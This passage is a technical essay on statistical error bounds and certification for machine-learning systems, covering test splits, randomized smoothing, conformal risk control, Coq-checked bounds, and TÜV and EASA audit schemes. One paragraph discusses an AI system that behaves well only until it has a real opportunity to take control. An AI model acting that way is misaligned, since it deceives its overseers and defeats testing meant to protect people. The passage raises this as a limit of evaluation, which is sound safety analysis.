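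Critics answer that a random split may not test a model on anything new. Suppose a language model trains on news, and ten outlets report each event in nearly the same words. If a random fifth of the articles goes into the test set, the chance that the other nine articles about a test article's event all go there too is about one in two million. Nearly every test article therefore describes an event that is also in the training data. The model could score 95% on the test and still do no better than guessing on new events. This overlap is hard to remove completely, because a search for exact copies is easy but misses paraphrases.

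This objection is sound, but it concerns how developers measure familiar accuracy and doesn't refute the correlation. Developers who can tell which articles describe the same event can keep those articles on one side of the split, just as a tester of handwriting software can hold out whole writers. Miller and colleagues did suspect that near-duplicates contribute to the scatter around the linear trend. When they built artificial CIFAR-10 data from altered copies of a few images, duplicates in the test set increased the spread in shifted accuracy much more than duplicates in the training set did.

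The correlation is good evidence against the idea that neural networks generally fail badly outside their training distribution. Researchers measured it on shifts such as fog, new cameras and later satellite images, for which they could collect labelled examples. Nobody can safely collect examples of an AI system with a real opportunity to take control. A system that behaved well only until it had such an opportunity would also be closer to the attacker's case than to fog, because the shift would coincide with the condition its behaviour depended on. The correlation gives no reason to expect such a system, but it can't rule one out, and splitting the existing data more cleanly wouldn't change that.

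## Where statistical bounds are used as certificates

A bound is easiest to trust when the tester creates the randomness behind it. An auditor can do this by choosing at random which predictions to check. Randomized smoothing does it by adding random noise to a single input, then uses the exact binomial limit to guarantee that small changes to that input won't change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

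### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing replaces a network with a vote. Given an image, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the network would most often give to copies of the image with random noise added. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far someone can alter the image without changing the result. If the network gives the winning label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, the result stays the same for any alteration shorter than

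radius = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each number in the image, and the length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest mistake has the same form, but it assumes a flat decision boundary. In smoothing, a flat boundary is the worst case. Altering the image shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies, and the winning label loses the largest share of them when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length r, the label still has at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches the radius. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't justify a larger radius.

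Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it. Suppose the numbers in an image run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the tester accepts a failure probability of one in a thousand:

1. The computer makes 100 noisy copies, and the network's most common label is "panda".
2. The computer makes 100,000 new copies, and the network labels 99,000 of them "panda".
3. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit on p, at 99.9% confidence, is 98.9%.
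4. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the radius is about 1.14.

An alteration of length 1 could change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 of them by 8 levels each.

The copies are independent because the computer draws the noise for each one separately. The image itself needn't be drawn at random, and an attacker may even have chosen it. The tester only has to trust the random number generator and keep the network fixed. Step 2 requires new copies because the tester picked "panda" after seeing the first 100.

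If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the exact limit certifies a radius of 3.81σ, compared with 2.52σ from Hoeffding's inequality. Even with the exact limit, certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same label. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to process 100,000 copies of one ImageNet picture, so 24 million would take more than seven hours.

The certificate covers the vote, not the original network, and the winning label may be wrong. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 67% of unaltered ImageNet pictures right, and 49% were both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it got 44% right, and 12% were both right and certified to a radius of 3. An attack that changes every number in a 224-by-224 colour picture by 8 levels has a length of about 12, far outside these radii.

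The 49% is an ordinary test result from 500 images. If they were a random sample, the exact 95% lower limit is about 45%. Each image's certificate has its own failure probability, so certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 99.9% confidence could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that should usually include the correct one. The tester gives each held-out example a score, which is higher when the classifier rates the correct label as less plausible. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than a threshold. With 999 held-out examples and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. The score of the new input's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most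 5% of the time.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution always satisfy it. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes conformal risk control, which extends the method from misses to any bounded loss that doesn't rise as the threshold loosens. For losses between 0 and 1, the tester chooses a threshold at which

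(total loss on n held-out examples + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target.

A threshold that makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 examples meets a target of 1.01%, which is below the exact 95% limit of 1.18%. The figure is lower because the guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over the held-out samples the tester might have drawn. In the example with 999 scores, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for about 48% of possible samples, though usually by less than a percentage point. Someone who wants 95% confidence in the particular threshold they use needs a stricter rule.

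The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. If 90% of questions are in English, with a 2% error rate, and the rest are in another language, with a 32% error rate, the system meets a 5% target overall. The tester can calibrate each language separately if there are enough examples of both. But no one can do this for every kind of input, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact conditional guarantees like these are generally impossible with finite samples.

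*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies risk control to language models that answer only when a confidence score is high enough. The tasks include extracting names from text, answering factual questions and classifying inputs. Kotte aims for 90% confidence that the average loss on answered inputs is below a target. The method tests thresholds from the strictest to the loosest and stops at the first failure. It needs no union bound because a certificate can be false only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes its test.

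Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. Hoeffding's bound certified 51, an empirical Bernstein bound 72 and a betting bound 80. Many of the rest failed because the model made too many mistakes, which a tighter bound can't fix. If the average loss over all inputs is μ and the target is α, the model must leave at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

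of the inputs unanswered, since each of those accounts for a loss of at most 1. To meet a 10% target on one name-extraction dataset, a 72-billion-parameter model with a loss of 24% must skip at least 15.6% of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with a loss of 42% must skip at least 35.6%.

Kotte also took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another, where the model's average loss exceeded the target. The system missed its target in 14 of 16 cases. An adaptive rule that updated the threshold after each answer did no better, but the rule as published lowers the threshold after a mistake, which makes the model answer more often. If the experiments used that rule, they aren't evidence against adaptive methods that raise the threshold after a mistake.

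For longer answers, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes methods that split the text into claims and remove the doubtful ones. The remaining text may read badly, so some methods have a language model rewrite it. The rewrite can introduce false claims that the guarantee on the filtered claims doesn't cover. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a method that chooses which language model to trust as a judge for each comparison. It guarantees the rate at which the models' judgments agree with people's, but not that the people were right.

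### Machine-checked bounds

A certificate needs a correct proof as well as true assumptions. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can verify the proof. One Coq development proves test-set and union bounds from Hoeffding's inequality and applies them to neural networks trained with ordinary software. Its example is a handwritten-digit classifier with ten hidden units, trained on 240,000 images and tested on 40,000.

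| Bits per weight | Test accuracy | Lower limit from training data | Lower limit from test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |
| 2 | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |

Storing each weight in 2 bits instead of 16 cuts the union bound's margin from 43 points to 15. The test-set margin is 1.6 points at a failure probability of about one in a billion. An exact binomial calculation would reduce the test-set margin to about 0.6 points for the 16-bit network.

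Coq confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can't confirm that the images were independent draws, that nobody used the test labels during development, or that future users will write similar digits. The proof also takes some textbook inequalities and the behaviour of computer arithmetic as axioms, and a small unverified program feeds the images to the network.

Checking proofs is still worthwhile, because published bounds such as Vashishtha's contain errors. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) contains a different error. The paper starts from formal verification, which can prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a region of inputs. If that answer is right and half of all inputs fall in the region, mistakes can occur only in the other half. For 10,000 test examples at 95% confidence,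 the paper's formula then reduces Hoeffding's margin from 1.22 percentage points to 1.00.

The proof adds up the differences between the true error and the loss on each example. In the verified region the loss is zero, so the difference equals the true error, but the proof treats it as zero. Suppose a network is always right inside the region and always wrong outside it, and its true error is 50%. Its mistakes on 10,000 examples then behave like coin flips. At a stated failure probability of one in a million, the formula gives a margin of 2.15 percentage points, but the bound fails about nine times in a million. At 95% confidence, slack elsewhere in the proof offsets this mistake for this network.

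A valid method bounds the error rate outside the region and multiplies that bound by the share of inputs there. If 100 mistakes occur among 5,000 examples outside the region, this lowers the overall limit from Hoeffding's inequality from 2.22% to 1.87%. The exact limit stays at 1.18% because it already accounts for how rare mistakes are.

Verification would help much more if the verified region covered nearly all inputs. A proof that the network is right on 99.9% of inputs limits its error to 0.1% without any labelled test. But the tester has to know what share of inputs the region covers, and Walker and Lomuscio assume that this share is known. For photographs, small neighbourhoods around known images would contain practically no new images.

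### Certification and regulation

TÜV AUSTRIA, a certification company, uses statistical tests in its audits of AI systems. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) lists three requirements: a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. The certificate's statistical claim is that performance in the defined domain exceeds the minimum, based on a test that has a limited chance of passing a system that falls short.

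In one example, the minimum accuracy is 90% and the acceptable chance of wrongly passing a system is 5%. A system that gets 94 of 100 cases right fails, because the exact lower limit on its accuracy is 88.5%. With 188 right out of 200, the observed accuracy is the same but the limit is 90.4%, so the system passes. The 200-case test allows at most 12 mistakes, and a system with a true accuracy of 94% would still fail it about 42% of the time. A developer confident of that accuracy has good reason to pay for a larger test.

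When auditors test several requirements on the same data, they have to divide the 5% among the requirements. The 188 correct answers correspond to a probability of 3.2%, which is low enough for a single requirement tested at 5% but not for one of two tested at 2.5% each.

The domain definition covers how inputs arise, what technical conditions they must meet and how to sample them. Suppose a program looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and the rest red. On a random sample, it could reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red one wrong. On a sample with equal numbers of each colour, it would have to get at least 60% of the red parts right to reach 80%. People may read the written definition differently, and their disagreement about the population can't be resolved mathematically. Schweighofer and colleagues appeal to the understanding of an "average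 informed user".

The audits also check for leaks between training and test data. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector whose developers randomly split 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, so the same patients appeared in both sets. Later versions kept each patient's scans together and performed worse. The white paper proposes the scheme as a way to make the EU AI Act's requirements concrete, since the Act still had no detailed procedure for assessing conformity.

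Aviation rules may also come to use error bounds. A research project for EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, looked for generalization guarantees that applicants could quantify. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month public consultation on them. According to its notice, the agency accepted comments on a new issue of its AI concept paper until August 12, 2026.

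EASA's draft guidance links the generalization bound to the safety assessment as a margin on measured performance. Suppose a system may fail on at most 5% of cases, and the applicant tests 10,000 cases and accepts a one in 10,000 chance that the bound is wrong. Hoeffding's margin is 2.1 points, so the system may fail on at most about 2.9% of the test cases. The exact binomial limit would allow about 4.2%. EASA's concept paper has so far excluded AI systems whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, so applicants don't have to demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that testing can't establish.

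### A certificate for 100 mistakes in 10,000

Suppose a hospital group wants a certificate for a program that reads chest X-rays. If a tester draws the test scans at random from a complete archive, the error bound holds for that archive, even if several scans come from one patient.

The result for the archive stays valid because the archive doesn't change. Applying it to next month's scans requires assuming that they will be similar, so the certificate needs an expiry date, which someone has to choose by judgement. The certificate also has to include the number of earlier tests on the same scans, because testing more programs on them raises the error limit.

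The hospitals may also want a limit on how often the program misses disease. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 scans show disease and the program misses 60 of them. Splitting the 5% failure probability equally between the two limits gives an upper limit of 1.22% on the overall error rate and 15.2% on the share of diseased scans it misses. The certificate below covers only the overall error rate.

| Item | Entry |
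|---|---|
| Claim | The error rate over the population below is at most 1.18%. |
| Classifier | Version 4.2 of the program, with fixed weights, image preparation and decision threshold, trained only on scans from before 2026 |
| Population | All 400,000 chest X-rays taken at three named hospitals from January 1 to June 30, 2026 |
| Sampling method | A computer drew 10,000 scans at random, with every scan equally likely. |
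| What counts as a mistake | Any answer that differs from the diagnosis agreed by two radiologists, or no answer |
| Result | 100 mistakes |
| Earlier looks | None. The developers froze the program before the draw and had seen no labels or scores from the sample. |
| Confidence | 95%, chosen before the test, using the one-sided exact binomial limit |
| Expiry | June 30, 2027, or earlier if the program, scanners, patient mix or diagnostic rules change |
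| Not covered | The rate of missed disease, error rates at individual hospitals, deliberately altered scans, and any guarantee for scans taken after June 30, 2026 |
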